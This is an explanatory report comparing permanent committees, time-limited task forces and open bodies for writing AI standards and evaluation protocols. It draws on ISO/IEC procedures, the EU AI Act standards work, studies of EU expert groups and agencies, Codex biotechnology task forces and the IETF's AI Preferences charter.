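# Setting up working groups for AI standards and evaluations: permanence, participation and time limits

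## What these groups are and the terms used to compare them

A technical standard is a written specification that lets different people make, describe or test something in the same way. Standards set paper sizes, plug shapes and the format of emails. Most are voluntary. They spread because customers ask for them or because products that don't follow them won't work with other products, and sometimes because a law refers to them. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) cover topics such as vocabulary, risk management inside companies and testing methods.

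An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system does under stated conditions. Its designers choose the tasks, the number of attempts and the tools the system is allowed, and the rule for scoring its answers. These choices all affect the result. Two laboratories can give the same model the same hundred questions and publish different scores because one allowed a single attempt and the other took the best of ten. An evaluation protocol is the document that specifies these choices. Once several organisations agree to use a protocol, it functions as a standard even if it isn't called one.

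The people who draft such a text form a working group. Whoever sets up the group decides how long it will last, who may join and who chooses the questions it works on. These decisions shape the text long before anyone votes on it.

### From proposal to published text

Standards bodies follow much the same process, though the details differ. *Standards at a glance*, an introductory guide from AI Standards Hub, describes six stages common to all of them, starting with a proposal that must show the work is necessary. Two large international bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), provide an example. Their members are national standards bodies, and their joint Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026) set out the following steps.

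1. **Proposal.** A national body or another eligible proposer puts forward a work item, meaning a single project to write or revise one standard. The committee's participating members (the countries that have accepted a duty to vote) normally have 12 weeks to answer. Approval takes two-thirds of those voting, plus a promise of experts from at least four of the members in favour, or five in a larger committee. The second condition makes it harder to approve work that nobody intends to do.
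2. **Drafting.** Experts in a working group write a working draft and revise it until they agree on it.
3. **Comment.** The committee circulates the draft to its members for at least eight weeks and must respond to every comment. It may go through several drafts before the chair judges that there is consensus.
4. **Vote.** All national bodies then have 12 weeks to vote on an enquiry draft. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the group makes technical changes afterwards, a final draft normally goes to a second vote of six weeks, with the same thresholds and no further technical changes.
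5. **Publication and revision.** ISO or IEC publishes the text within six weeks. The committee must review a first edition within five years, and then confirms, revises, amends or withdraws it.

The default voting and comment periods add up to 38 weeks, not counting the time needed to write drafts and answer objections. A committee can shorten or skip some of these periods. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the final vote after 36 months, though they can extend that limit once, by up to a year.

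ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition to substantial issues by "any important part of the concerned interests", and add that it need not mean unanimity. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection counts as sustained. They must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but they do not have to succeed. An objector who loses can appeal but has no veto.

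For most standards, publication is the last formal step until the next review. Harmonised standards have a further step, and the European Commission described the process in its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry of September 2025. The Commission asks a recognised European standards body to write a standard in support of an EU law, then assesses the result. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From that day, a manufacturer that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities take it to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. Even a finished standard does not have this legal effect until it is cited.

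In June 2021, two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, which is responsible for drafting standards for the EU's AI Act. The committee cannot simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI within an organisation, to cover the Act's requirement on quality management. The Commission judged it unsuitable because the standard and the Act define risk differently and the management system has a different purpose in each.

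### Three forms and two separate choices

A permanent committee has a subject area and no end date, and takes on successive projects. The main international example in AI is SC 42, a subcommittee of JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology. The founding resolution, ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Establishment of a new subcommittee on Artificial intelligence* (2017), recommended an open-ended programme ranging from foundational standards and computational methods to trustworthiness and societal concerns, and added the big-data work of an existing working group. In December 2020, ISO listed six published standards under SC 42 and 22 in development. ISO now says 58 of the committee's standards contribute to the United Nations' development goals. It gives an end date for the chair's term (2027) but none for the committee.

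Experts can join SC 42's working groups only through a national body or a liaison organisation, which is a non-voting outside body that the committee has voted to admit. Within the groups, experts from national bodies act in a personal capacity.

A time-limited task force is set up to produce stated deliverables and dissolves on a set date or on completion, unless someone renews it. In ISO/IEC, this is called an ad hoc group, and it studies one precisely defined problem and reports to its parent committee. The committee must approve a target date before the group starts and disband the group when its work is over. SC 42 had at least two such groups in 2020, one on outreach and one on liaison with SC 38, the committee for cloud computing. A similar rule now applies to the working groups that write standards. ISO or IEC closes a working group six months after it finishes its last project, unless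 the committee's manager can point to further work.

An open standards body lets anyone take part without nomination by a government, company or national body. The standard example is the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical specifications on which the internet runs. It has no formal membership, and people take part as individual contributors, often by email. The IETF has more than 100 working groups, according to *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (Salz, 2026), a draft revision of its rules. The groups decide by "rough consensus", under which the dominant view prevails and the chair judges which view that is. Salz warns chairs against judging dominance by the volume or persistence of messages, since one or two people may be writing most of them.

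The name "task force" suggests a temporary group, but the IETF has been running since 1986. A history on CircleID, drawn from the IETF's meeting records, puts 21 people at the first meeting, all from United States government agencies and their contractors. Their brief was to solve near-term engineering problems on the Defense Department's internet. A meeting in 1994 drew 1,079 participants from 441 organisations in 18 countries. By then the ARPANET, the research network that several of the founding participants had operated, was gone. The IETF had outlasted its original task and opened to wider participation, though neither change required the other.

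Permanence and openness are therefore two choices. The IETF makes the point a second time in its internal structure, since it is a permanent body whose working groups have charters that commit them to particular tasks. When a group completes its tasks it closes, though its mailing list may stay up. One current group, known as PROCON, is responsible for the revised rules that Salz edits. Each combination of the two choices has a real occupant:

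| | Anyone may join | Members need a nomination or admission |
|---|---|---|
| **No end date** | The IETF as a whole, since 1986 | SC 42, since 2017 |
| **Ends with its task** | PROCON, an IETF working group revising the IETF's procedures | SC 42's ad hoc group on liaison with SC 38, active in 2020 |

The rows are more similar than they look, because SC 42 and the IETF are both lasting bodies that contain temporary groups. Each body gives its groups a place to keep the finished text and someone to decide whether that text needs a successor. A free-standing task force has to get these from somewhere else.

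The categories also overlap. IETF working groups may give a hard problem to a "design team" with closed membership and private meetings, as long as the full group can reject or change the result. ISO and IEC have an open type of group, the Standardization Evaluation Group, which normally lasts 18 to 24 months and recruits through an open call to experts inside and outside the two organisations. It can recommend new work but takes no votes and may not write a standard, so ISO and IEC are most open to participation where no binding text can result. SC 42 also runs workshops with developers, researchers and other outsiders, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 reports that several new projects have come out of them.

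### Inclusiveness, agenda capture and lock-in

Inclusiveness is the extent to which affected interests can join a group (access), do join it (participation) and change what it writes (influence). A rule that anyone may join does little to determine who shapes the text. It helps to count participants by interest category, which is a class of participants with a similar stake, such as developers, users, public authorities or civil society.

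Access is the easiest to observe, by reading the entry rules and adding up the fees, travel and hours. Measuring participation would mean counting attendance, comments and drafts from each category. The environmental coalition ECOS shows how the two can differ. It has representatives following JTC 21, but the European Commission found that it seemed to monitor the work without taking an active part in technical discussions. The consumer body ANEC, which has the same formal standing, has experts in every working group.

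Neither fact shows whether the text of any standard changed as a result, and attendance figures can be misleading on this point. At the 1994 IETF meeting, the three largest delegations in CircleID's table, from Hewlett-Packard, Cisco and IBM, totaled 101 people, less than a tenth of those attending, so no company dominated by headcount. But Salz observes that in most working groups a few dedicated participants do most of the work, and a headcount cannot identify them.

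To measure influence, an observer has to trace comments into the text. Under ISO/IEC procedure, the committee's secretariat sends national bodies a report after the enquiry vote, containing every comment and the secretariat's observations on each. A reader could use this report to work out the share of each category's comments that led to a change. Comments differ in importance, so a hundred accepted grammar corrections should not count for more than one accepted change to a pass mark. It is harder to know whom a commenter represents. The Commission says that the platform where JTC 21 keeps its documents records only one affiliation for each expert, the national body that appointed them.

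Agenda capture is control by one interest over which questions a group takes up, in what order and from whose draft. The choice of draft matters because amending a text is much easier than replacing it. Under the ISO/IEC rules, whoever proposes a work item should make every effort to supply a first draft and must nominate a project leader. This is a sensible way to start work, but it means a successful proposer may supply the question, the first draft and the project leader. An observer could record who proposed each item, who wrote the first draft and who led the work.

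A high concentration of proposals from one company would only be a warning sign, since that company may file most of them because nobody else bothered. The evidence of control is in the proposals that failed or never came to a vote, which are harder to find. The IETF tries to catch the problem before a group gets its charter, when IETF managers consider whether interest is wide enough that the group would not look like a single vendor's project.

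Lock-in occurs when a group or standard persists because replacing it costs more than keeping it, even when a better one exists. For a text, it could be measured by how many times a committee has confirmed the text unchanged, how many laws, contracts and other standards refer to it, and how much switching would cost users. Age alone is a poor measure, since a fifty-year-old standard for screw threads may have lasted because it is right. Anyone claiming lock-in has to name the better alternative that people are turning down. For a group, the relevant evidence is how long it continues after its last deliverable and what reason its leaders give for continuing.

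The rules of a standards body can make lock-in more or less likely. ISO and IEC allow a committee to confirm an international standard any number of times, for up to 12 years at a time. A Publicly Available Specification, which is a lighter kind of document, lapses after six years at most unless the committee converts it into something else. This is a sunset clause, a rule that ends a text or a group on a set date unless someone acts. It puts the burden of effort on those who want to keep the document, whereas the rule for international standards puts it on those who want to end one.

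All this matters more for AI than for screw threads. Some AI standards are due to acquire legal effect, because the AI Act states requirements for high-risk systems in general terms and leaves much of the technical detail to JTC 21. An imbalance in who writes the standards could therefore affect what companies must do. AI systems also change within months. If a project used its full 36 months under the ISO/IEC limit, several generations of models could be released and replaced before the final vote, and the first edition might then stand for another five years. A group that closes promptly avoids some of that inertia but may leave nobody in charge when its test stops measuring anything useful. Taking longer does not guarantee a usable text either. When the Commission replied to the Ombudsman, more than four years after JTC 21 began, it had not yet cited any harmonised standards for the AI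 Act and was considering guidance of its own to fill the gap.

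## Choosing between a permanent committee, a time-limited task force and an open body

The main argument for a permanent committee is that its members remember its earlier work. They know why an earlier draft dropped a requirement and which sentence the test laboratories kept misreading, and a new group would have to learn this again. A permanent committee can also correct a faulty text without anyone first having to get approval for a new group. Members who expect to work together again next year have a reason to keep their promises.

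Regular contact also helps rule-writers who know too little about the industry they regulate. Arras and Beyers (2019), in *Access to European Union Agencies*, quote an official who did not want to work for "the authority that lives in the ivory tower" and issue rules that nobody could comply with. A standing committee gives such an official people to consult before issuing a rule.

Critics answer that members who know each other well come to share a view of the subject, that leaders recruit people they already know, and that a committee can always find another project. Many kinds of organisation outlive their original purpose, and a committee with no end date never has to justify continuing. Defenders reply that a committee can rotate its members and close its idle working groups, as ISO and IEC now do after six months. That deals with idleness, but not with a busy committee that is working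 on the wrong things.

A time-limited task force appeals to people who want one problem solved. Someone who would refuse an open-ended seat may agree to 18 months. A narrow mandate lets the chair rule side issues out of order, and if the group fails, its sponsor can let it lapse without having to abolish it. But after the group closes, the experts leave while the text stays in use. The sponsor can always reconvene the group, but somebody has to notice the need, make the case and find a host, and the text becomes more outdated in the meantime.

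Open bodies let in people an organiser might not know or think to invite, such as a student or competitor who has found a flaw in a test. Publishing drafts also exposes mistakes while they are still easy to fix. The usual complaint is that open entry favours those who can afford to keep attending. A large company can pay staff to follow every meeting, but a consumer group with four employees cannot. Defenders of the IETF would answer that its chairs do not decide by headcount, though chairs can only weigh objections that participants raise.

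### Permanent and temporary groups at the European Commission

All of these arguments are plausible, and some of them can be checked. The European Commission is a good place to look because it runs hundreds of expert groups, some permanent and some temporary. These are panels of outside experts that advise its departments. According to the Commission, they may give opinions, recommendations or reports but take no binding decisions, so they are not standards committees. Still, officials who set one up face the same choice about how long it should last and whom to invite.

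Gornitzka and Sverdrup (2015), in *Societal Inclusion in Expert Venues*, built a database of the 1,236 groups on the Commission's register in January 2007. They recorded whether each group was permanent or temporary, whether it had formal status, its task and which kinds of organisation had a member in it. Permanent groups were common. Gornitzka and Sverdrup (2007), in *Who Consults?*, had already concluded that "a great share" of the groups had become lasting parts of the system. The register has since shrunk, and the Commission has more recently counted around 660 groups and 460 sub-groups.

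National ministries and agencies dominated the membership. Organisations from outside government sat in 498 groups, or 40 percent. Business was present in 29 percent of all groups, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) in 17 percent, professional associations in 13 percent, trade unions and employers' bodies in 12 percent, and consumer organisations in 8 percent. These interests tended to appear together, so a group with a business member was more likely than other groups to have a consumer member too. Business and consumer members were both less common in groups where national ministries took part.

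Gornitzka and Sverdrup expected permanent groups to bring in more outsiders, reasoning that after years of repeated contact, officials come to consult an organisation out of routine. To test this, they compared permanent and temporary groups while holding constant the group's task and formal status, the EU's legal powers in the field, the type and age of the department's responsibilities, and the number of interest groups active in the area.

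Overall, permanent groups were only 2.4 percentage points more likely to include an outside interest, with a standard error of 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about four points to a rise of about nine. The best predictor was the number of interest groups already active at EU level in that policy area. The full model explained only about a tenth of the variation, so factors outside it mostly determine who gets a seat.

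Only consumer organisations were significantly more likely to sit in permanent groups than in comparable temporary ones, with odds about three times as high. Business, NGOs, unions and professional associations showed no significant difference. If 5 percent of temporary groups had a consumer member, threefold odds would mean that about 14 percent of similar permanent groups had one. That is a large difference, but most permanent groups would still have no consumer member. Testing five kinds of organisation makes a chance finding more likely, but the consumer result is strong enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

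A comparison of groups at a single date cannot show why the difference exists. A consumer body with few staff may benefit more from a long-term seat, because learning the subject takes the same effort whether the group meets for one year or ten. Or the Commission may handle the subjects that consumer bodies care about, such as product safety, in permanent groups, in which case making some other group permanent would not bring consumer bodies into it.

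Formal status was linked to the presence of more kinds of organisation than permanence was. The odds of finding unions or employers' bodies were 3.3 times as high in formal groups as in informal ones. The odds were 1.8 times as high for consumer organisations and 1.5 times as high for NGOs. Professional associations were less likely to appear in formal groups, and business was about as likely to appear in either. An organiser worried about who is missing might therefore gain more by giving the group written, official status than by removing its end date, though here too the link may not be causal.

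*Enlightened Decision Making* (Gornitzka and Sverdrup, 2010) found that scientists, by contrast, were more likely to take part in temporary and informal groups, and at an early stage of policymaking. It also found that they sat in about a third of all groups, rarely on their own. An organiser of AI testing will usually want both academics and representatives of the people a system affects. If the Commission's pattern carries over, a short and informal group would make it easier to recruit the academics and harder to recruit the consumer bodies.

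Gornitzka and Sverdrup say that their data show which organisations had access to the groups, but not how members behaved or whether the advice changed any policy. Because the register listed groups active in January 2007, it leaves out a temporary group that finished its work in 2005, and temporary groups that ran for longer are more likely to appear. The analysis also records only whether each type of organisation was present, so one consumer representative among thirty lobbyists counts the same as ten. Nobody assessed the quality of the advice, so the study cannot show whether permanent groups write better texts than temporary ones.

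### Invited seats and open calls

The case for open bodies rests on the idea that letting anyone take part produces a more varied group than inviting members does. Arras and Beyers tested a similar idea at nine EU agencies, which regulate specific fields such as banking, medicines and chemicals. Each agency used both open consultations and permanent advisory committees, whose members it largely chose itself. In a consultation, the agency published a proposal, accepted comments from anyone, and then issued a report summarising the comments and explaining what it had changed.

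Arras and Beyers listed everyone outside government who had answered a consultation in 2013 or 2014, and everyone with a committee seat. The list had 2,280 organisations and individuals, of which 278 belonged to a committee. They sorted them into four types. "Regulated business" means the industry that the agency's rules target directly, so at the chemicals agency a chemicals manufacturer is regulated business and a carmaker is other business. Their counts give the following shares, where anyone dealing with two agencies is counted twice.

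| | Open consultations | Permanent committees |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated business | 54% | 42% |
| Other business | 20% | 17% |
| Non-business interests (NGOs, unions, consumers, patients) | 6% | 21% |
| Experts and professional bodies | 19% | 19% |
| Number counted | 2,248 | 382 |

At the European Banking Authority, open consultations drew a narrower mix of participants than committees did. Non-business interests made up 2 percent of consultation participants and 23 percent of committee members. The consultations reached more non-business organisations, 143 compared with 82 for the committees, but they also drew a very large number of responses overall.

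The two columns add up to the total number of observations in the study, so a committee member that also answered a consultation seems to be counted only as a committee member. Counting all the committee members in the open column as well would raise its non-business share from 6 percent to about 9, which would reduce the gap but not eliminate it.

Invitation did not have the same effect at all nine agencies. At three of them, regulated business made up a larger share of committee members than of consultation respondents. At the European Food Safety Authority, one of the three, it made up 24 percent of those who answered open calls and 49 percent of committee members. That agency faced a public row in November 2015 after it judged that the weedkiller glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer, contrary to the view of the International Agency for Research on Cancer. The argument soon moved from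 the chemical to the agency's contacts with industry. An organiser who chooses the members will be blamed whether the choices correct an imbalance or make it worse.

Legal rules may explain part of the difference. The founding laws of six of the nine agencies require them to involve specific interests. In those six, non-business organisations were clearly more likely than regulated businesses to hold a committee seat, relative to how many of each took part overall. In the other three, the estimate pointed the same way but was too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. Three agencies are too few to show that officials would balance a committee without being required to.

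Committees also favoured insiders. Arras and Beyers estimate that the probability of a committee seat rose from 8 to 43 percent for organisations that also sat in one of the Commission's expert groups. This was as true of NGOs as of companies. The finding supports critics of permanent committees on one point, that a committee can be balanced between business and non-business and still consist of the same few dozen organisations that sit on other bodies.

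Whether a group's membership counts as balanced depends on what it is compared with. Rasmussen and Gross (2014) note in *Biased access?* that studies of interest groups often have no clear benchmark for calling a membership biased. A committee that is 21 percent non-business seems to represent non-business interests well compared with a consultation at 6 percent, but it might seem to underrepresent them compared with the share of people who live with the results.

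A larger problem in applying these findings to standards bodies is that the comparison mixes permanence with openness, because the agencies' committees were permanent and closed while their consultations were temporary and open. The consultations also only let people comment on a finished proposal, whereas anyone in an IETF working group can argue over the draft from the first day. The study shows that removing the entry requirement is not enough to bring consumers in, and it suggests that reserving seats for them works better, but it does not show that open bodies exclude them.

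### Codex Alimentarius and its task forces

The Codex Alimentarius Commission sets international food standards for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization. It runs permanent committees and also sets up ad hoc intergovernmental task forces for particular subjects, then dissolves them. Its work on genetically modified food is an example of a temporary group succeeding while its subject remained active.

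Codex created its first biotechnology task force in 1999, with Japan as host. Under Codex Alimentarius' *Terms of reference (ToRs)*, the group was to write standards, guidelines or other principles for foods derived from biotechnology, work closely with the permanent committees where their subjects overlapped, and take full account of existing work by national authorities and international organisations. These terms did little to stop the group from taking on new topics, but the 2003 end date limited its work.

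The task force first met in Chiba in March 2000. Although it was temporary, its members came from much the same groups as a permanent committee's, with government delegates, scientists, and consumer and industry representatives, according to Food Law News' *Task Force analyses the risks of foods derived from biotechnology* (2000).

By 2003 the group had produced three texts. One set out principles for analysing the risks of these foods, and the other two covered safety assessment for genetically modified plants and microorganisms. The Commission adopted all three and agreed that the work was complete. Codex Alimentarius' *Ad Hoc Intergovernmental Task Force on Food Derived from Biotechnology* recounts that the Commission immediately began to discuss a second task force. The obvious gap in the first group's work was that it had not covered animals.

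The new group met in September 2005, more than two years after Codex had declared the old one's work complete. The Commission had asked Japan to prepare a project proposal and considered it at the next session, in the summer of 2004, according to Codex Alimentarius' *Matters Referred to the Task Force by the Commission* (2005). At that session it re-established the task force for four years, as the International Institute for Sustainable Development reported in *27th session of the FAO/WHO Codex Alimentarius Commission reconvenes task force*.

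This was formally a new body, but much carried over from the earlier one. Japan hosted again in Chiba, and Codex numbered the meeting the fifth session. Hiroshi Yoshikura chaired both groups, from 2000 to 2003 and from 2005 to 2008, according to the title page of Yoshikura's *Debate on Foods Derived from Biotechnology in Codex Alimentarius*. A circular letter from Codex Alimentarius gave members the earlier group's principles, its guideline on plants and the questions it had put to outside experts at its first meeting. Codex had kept much of what a permanent committee keeps, such as the files and an experienced chair, while still making the group apply to be re-established.

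In September 2007 the task force approved three sets of guidelines and sent them to the Commission. According to IISD, one topic was how countries should assess imported food containing low levels of genetically modified material they had not approved. The lasting results were a guideline on genetically modified animals and an addition to the 2003 plant guideline. Codex dissolved the group in 2008.

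In this case, a later task force revised a text that an earlier one had written, which answers one objection to temporary groups. But for more than two years no group was meeting, and whether that gap did any harm depends on how urgently countries needed the missing guidance. The case is less useful for judging speed. The first task force took four years from creation to adopted texts, longer than the 36 months ISO and IEC normally allow a project to reach its final vote, but it produced three texts and their limit is for one. Codex did not give the same job to a permanent committee, so no direct comparison is possible.

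A code of practice for quick-frozen foods shows what can happen when no group is responsible for maintaining a standard. A joint expert group wrote the code in 1976, and Codex and its partner abolished the group in 1999. According to Codex Alimentarius' *Ad hoc Codex Intergovernmental Task Force on the Processing and Handling*, the code needed revising by 2004. The Commission first accepted an offer from the United States to work on the revision by correspondence. Some issues remained unresolved, so Codex had to create a task force, hosted by Thailand, to finish the revision. Codex Alimentarius' *Terms of reference (ToRs)* for the task force required it to resolve all outstanding issues within two years, in a single session. Such a tight mandate was possible only because others had already done most of the drafting.

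FAO lists Codex task forces on biotechnology, quick-frozen foods, animal feeding, fruit and vegetable juices, and antimicrobial resistance, and marks all five as dissolved. Codex closed the last of these even though antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive the drugs used against them, remains a problem. A task force can finish its assignment before the wider problem is solved, provided that the parent body still exists to take the matter up again.

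### Five questions for choosing a form

Permanence and openness are separate choices, so an organiser rarely has to pick one pure form. An organiser can more easily decide the end date, the rules for joining and who owns the text one at a time, by asking the following questions in order.

1. Is the task one-off? The organiser should be able to name the document whose publication would finish the job. If so, a task force is enough. If the real task is a series of standards on one subject, a permanent committee is the better choice, because each new task force would need its own proposal and might leave a gap like the one at Codex.

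2. Will the text need upkeep? If it will, some lasting body has to agree to own it before drafting begins. Once the group has closed, there may be nobody left to ask.

3. How fast does the subject change? The answer sets how often the owner should review the text. People often treat rapid change as a reason for a temporary group, since a permanent one may become set in its ways. But rapid change also means more revisions, and revisions need someone who is still there to make them. The faster the subject moves, the more it helps to combine short drafting projects with a permanent owner.

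4. Who bears the cost of an error? Sometimes it falls on the people who would join anyway, as when two manufacturers agree on a bad connector and neither can sell it. Open entry works well there, because those with something to lose will turn up. If the cost falls on people with no staff to send, the organiser should reserve seats for their representatives and take open comments as well. The experience of the EU agencies supports this, with the reservations already given.

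5. Does a competent body exist? It needs to know the subject, have the authority to adopt the text and be willing to maintain it. Where such a body exists, the new group should go inside it. Where none does, the sponsors have two things to set up, and the group that writes the first draft is the easier one.

Suppose several governments want a shared protocol for testing how well AI models can find and exploit security holes in software. They can name the document they need, so the first answer points to a task force, but the second and third show that a task force alone would not be enough. If the test problems leak, developers may train on them, knowingly or not, and models will then score well by recalling the answers. Even without a leak, models may improve until they all pass and the test no longer tells them apart. Someone must be able to replace the problems within months, so a five-year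 review would be too slow.

The sponsors are most likely to get the fourth question wrong. The natural members are AI developers and security researchers, but if the test understates what a model can do, the harm may fall on a hospital or small firm whose network an attacker breaks into with the model's help. The group should therefore reserve seats for people who defend such networks. Full openness is also a bad idea, because publishing the live problems would spoil the test and might help attackers. The group could publish the scoring rules, the number of attempts and the reasons for its choices, and let a small closed team write the problems, much as the IETF does with its design teams.

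SC 42, the permanent ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, could serve as the parent body and host a working group for the protocol. Its 38 weeks of default comment and voting periods are tolerable for a document that specifies how to run and score the test, but much too long for replacing leaked problems. The sponsors could ask SC 42 to own the protocol and a public testing laboratory to keep the problem set, under a rule setting out who may change what. This arrangement is more complicated than a single committee, and the two owners will sometimes disagree. The sponsors should wait to start the task force until a laboratory agrees to take on the problem set.

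## Writing the charter and controlling the agenda

Once the sponsors have a host for the group and an owner for its text, they can write the charter, which sets what the group will work on. Drafting the charter gives anyone who wants to keep a topic out of a standard a good opportunity to do so, because the group never votes on topics outside its charter.

### Who decides whether a group should exist

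Anyone can propose an IETF working group, but the proposer needs the consent of an area director, a manager who oversees part of the IETF's work. The draft rules that Salz edits, which would replace the existing ones (RFC 2418), say the area director should consider whether the goals are achievable in a reasonable time, whether the IETF would have some real influence over the technology, and whether the proposers want help with a design or only want the IETF to approve one they have finished elsewhere.

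If the answers are unclear, the area director can require an exploratory meeting, which the IETF calls a "Birds of a Feather" session. The proposers present the problem and see who attends. A topic normally gets one such meeting and never more than two. Salz estimates that a group needs four or five active people to run it and at least another one or two dozen to attend and comment, so low attendance suggests that the group may not be viable. Sometimes the discussion settles the matter and somebody only has to write it up.

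The prospective chair and the area director then negotiate the charter. The area directors, acting together as the Internet Engineering Steering Group, can approve it, ask for changes or reject it. Before deciding, they publish the draft for at least a week, including on a mailing list for other standards organisations. Salz argues for outside review because people who know their own subject may know little about how the internet fits together, and can reach "good working group consensus about a bad design".

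In other systems, different people make this decision. At the IETF, a company with an idea for a project has to start by persuading an area director. At ISO/IEC, it has to start by persuading a national body or another eligible proposer. In the European system, a Commission request sets the programme for harmonised standards, so the company would probably do best to lobby Commission officials while they are still writing the request.

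### The aipref charter, clause by clause

The IETF's AI Preferences (aipref) group is trying to give websites a standard way to state how AI companies may use their content. Nottingham (2025) notes in *IETF setting standards for AI preferences* that many publishers and authors object to AI companies using their work without permission or payment. Websites can already use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers (programs that copy web pages) what they may fetch, but a site that objects to AI training has to list each company's crawler separately.

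The group grew out of a workshop and an informal side meeting, according to IETF's *AI Preferences* (2025), a log of the charter's review. An area director posted the first draft on 19 November 2024, and the steering group approved the charter seven weeks later, on 7 January 2025.

A charter starts by stating the problem the group will work on. The charter on the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page covers preferences about content used in AI "model development, deployment, and use". During the review, Éric Vyncke, a member of the steering group, commented that he understood "development" but wondered what "deployment, use" meant. The words stayed in. An AI system can look up a web page while answering a question, without any training, and participants have never agreed on how a website should be able to refuse this. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports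 that they were still arguing about it nearly two years later.

The scope then limits which solutions the group may consider. Aipref may put preferences in a file's metadata or send them through the protocol that delivers the file. The scope can also protect people who rely on earlier standards. For example, the IETF's calendar group, calext, must keep its extensions compatible with existing standards or justify any break.

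IETF rules don't require a list of exclusions, but aipref's charter has one with four entries:

- technical enforcement of preferences
- protocols for authenticating or authorising crawlers
- registries of preferences
- auditing and other transparency measures for AI training

The second entry almost contradicted the rest of the charter. Paul Wouters, another member of the steering group, blocked approval in December 2024 because the draft put robots.txt in scope but excluded authorising crawlers, which is what robots.txt does. The area director posted new versions the next day and Wouters withdrew the block. The approved text excludes only "application layer protocols" for authorising crawlers. Without this correction, the group might have spent its first months arguing over whether it could work on robots.txt.

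Excluding enforcement and auditing had a larger effect. It kept the group out of a much bigger technical and legal project, but it also means AI companies can ignore the signals the group designs. The group's draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), lets whoever receives a preference decide whether to follow it.

The group also won't produce a way to check whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt, because the charter rules out writing an audit method. Digiday's *WTF is the AI training opt-out policy token?* reports figures from the measurement firm ScalePost as a sign that crawlers rarely read the file. Crawlers run by four large AI companies made about a billion requests in 30 days across more than 50 publisher properties, and only 0.15 percent were for robots.txt. That is still about 1.5 million requests, or up to a thousand a day for the average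 property, and a crawler that has read the file once can then fetch thousands of pages. The figures also don't show whether the companies obeyed what they read, which a good audit method could show.

The charter lists three deliverables: a vocabulary for stating preferences, a way of attaching them to content, and a method for reconciling preferences that conflict. Keller and Thomson have put the third into the vocabulary draft, under which the more restrictive preference applies. Separating the vocabulary from the means of attachment lets other bodies reuse the vocabulary in their own formats, but it also makes related projects harder to fit in. When a participant asked about one such project, Mark Nottingham, one of the group's two chairs, attributed the difficulty to that split in the charter, according to minutes from the IETF (2026).

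For liaison, the charter names two bodies concerned with image and news formats, the International Press Telecommunications Council and the PLUS Coalition, and two that control web formats. Vyncke had complained that an early draft seemed to have the IETF informing these bodies without listening to them. The final wording is more polite, but the stated aim of the liaison is still to help others build the results into their formats. The charter doesn't specify whose comments the group must answer, or when.

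The charter has no clause on closing. Under the IETF's general rules, the group ends when it has met its goals, unless the steering group approves a revised charter. This works if everyone can tell when the goals have been met. Aipref's chairs said in March 2026 that they were trying to finish a "minimum viable product", and the August draft defines only two kinds of use, AI training and search. If the group publishes that much, some participants will say it has done its job, and others will point to the word "use" in the charter's first sentence to argue that it hasn't. A sponsor can avoid this argument by listing in the charter the questions whose answers would complete the work. A group without such a list may be better off admitting it, as calext does in its charter by describing itself as long-running.

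### Milestones that moved

Salz recommends a milestone every three to six months, each tied to something finished, such as "Internet-Draft finished", rather than to an activity such as "discuss via email". Aipref had only two milestones, which were to send the vocabulary and the attachment method to the steering group for publication. The first draft of the charter set them for August and December 2025, but a revision during the review moved the second to August as well. Both were then due less than eight months after the group began, with no earlier milestones.

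The group still aimed to submit in August when it met in summer 2025, according to the meeting's minutes, IETF's *AI Preferences*. It then held an unsuccessful "last call", the final round of objections within a working group. This ended on 18 September, according to the subject line of Nottingham (2025), *WG Last Call*. Five days later, the area director moved both dates back by a year, according to the IETF's history of the group. IETF's *Session Summary* (2025) described the group as "back to square one" by November, but the summary is machine-written and the IETF warns that it may be inaccurate.

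The group missed the new dates too. By July 2026 the IETF listed the attachment draft as expired, as it does with any draft that goes six months without an update. The vocabulary draft of 19 August 2026 carried a warning in capitals that its contents did not reflect consensus. In early November, Cooper said the wording of "AI training" was nearly settled and there was provisional agreement on most of the wording of "search".

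Aipref is not unusual in this. The charter of another IETF group, asdf, which writes descriptions of connected devices, was last changed in February 2026 and still listed seven milestones dated between September 2024 and September 2025. Under Salz's draft rules, chairs can change a milestone's date without first asking the area director. Outsiders can see from an IETF milestone what the group hopes to do. Missing one has no automatic consequence, whereas ISO and IEC cancel a late project.

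An earlier milestone might still have helped. If the charter had required the working group to list the uses its vocabulary would cover, with a deadline of, say, April 2025, the steering group would have seen the disagreement over AI use within months. It could then have narrowed the charter or split off the disputed part. Instead, the working group removed the contentious terms itself, more than a year after it started.

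### Five ways to control an agenda

A participant can gain control over what a group writes by proposing the work, since the proposer chooses the question. Aipref was set up to work out how a website can state a preference, but some publishers would rather have asked how an AI company obtains permission. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers working on AI standards, told Digiday that an opt-out signal treats content as available for training unless its owner objects. Wouters had a similar worry in December 2024, that "preferences" might not mean what some people wanted it to mean, such as "disallow". The vocabulary draft doesn't define what the absence of a stated preference means, but a company that finds no objection will presumably go ahead.

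Supplying the first draft or editing the group's text is another way to influence the agenda, though in a group that works by consensus others can still take things out. The group's vocabulary replaced an individual draft by Paul Keller of the think tank Open Future, according to the cover page of the December 2025 version (Keller and Thomson). Keller went on to co-edit the group's text with Martin Thomson of Mozilla. When a small design team meeting in London could not agree whether to keep a broad category for AI inference (running a model, as opposed to training it), the editors decided to keep it, according to Open Future (2026). The category had been removed by August 2026 because the wider group never agreed to it.

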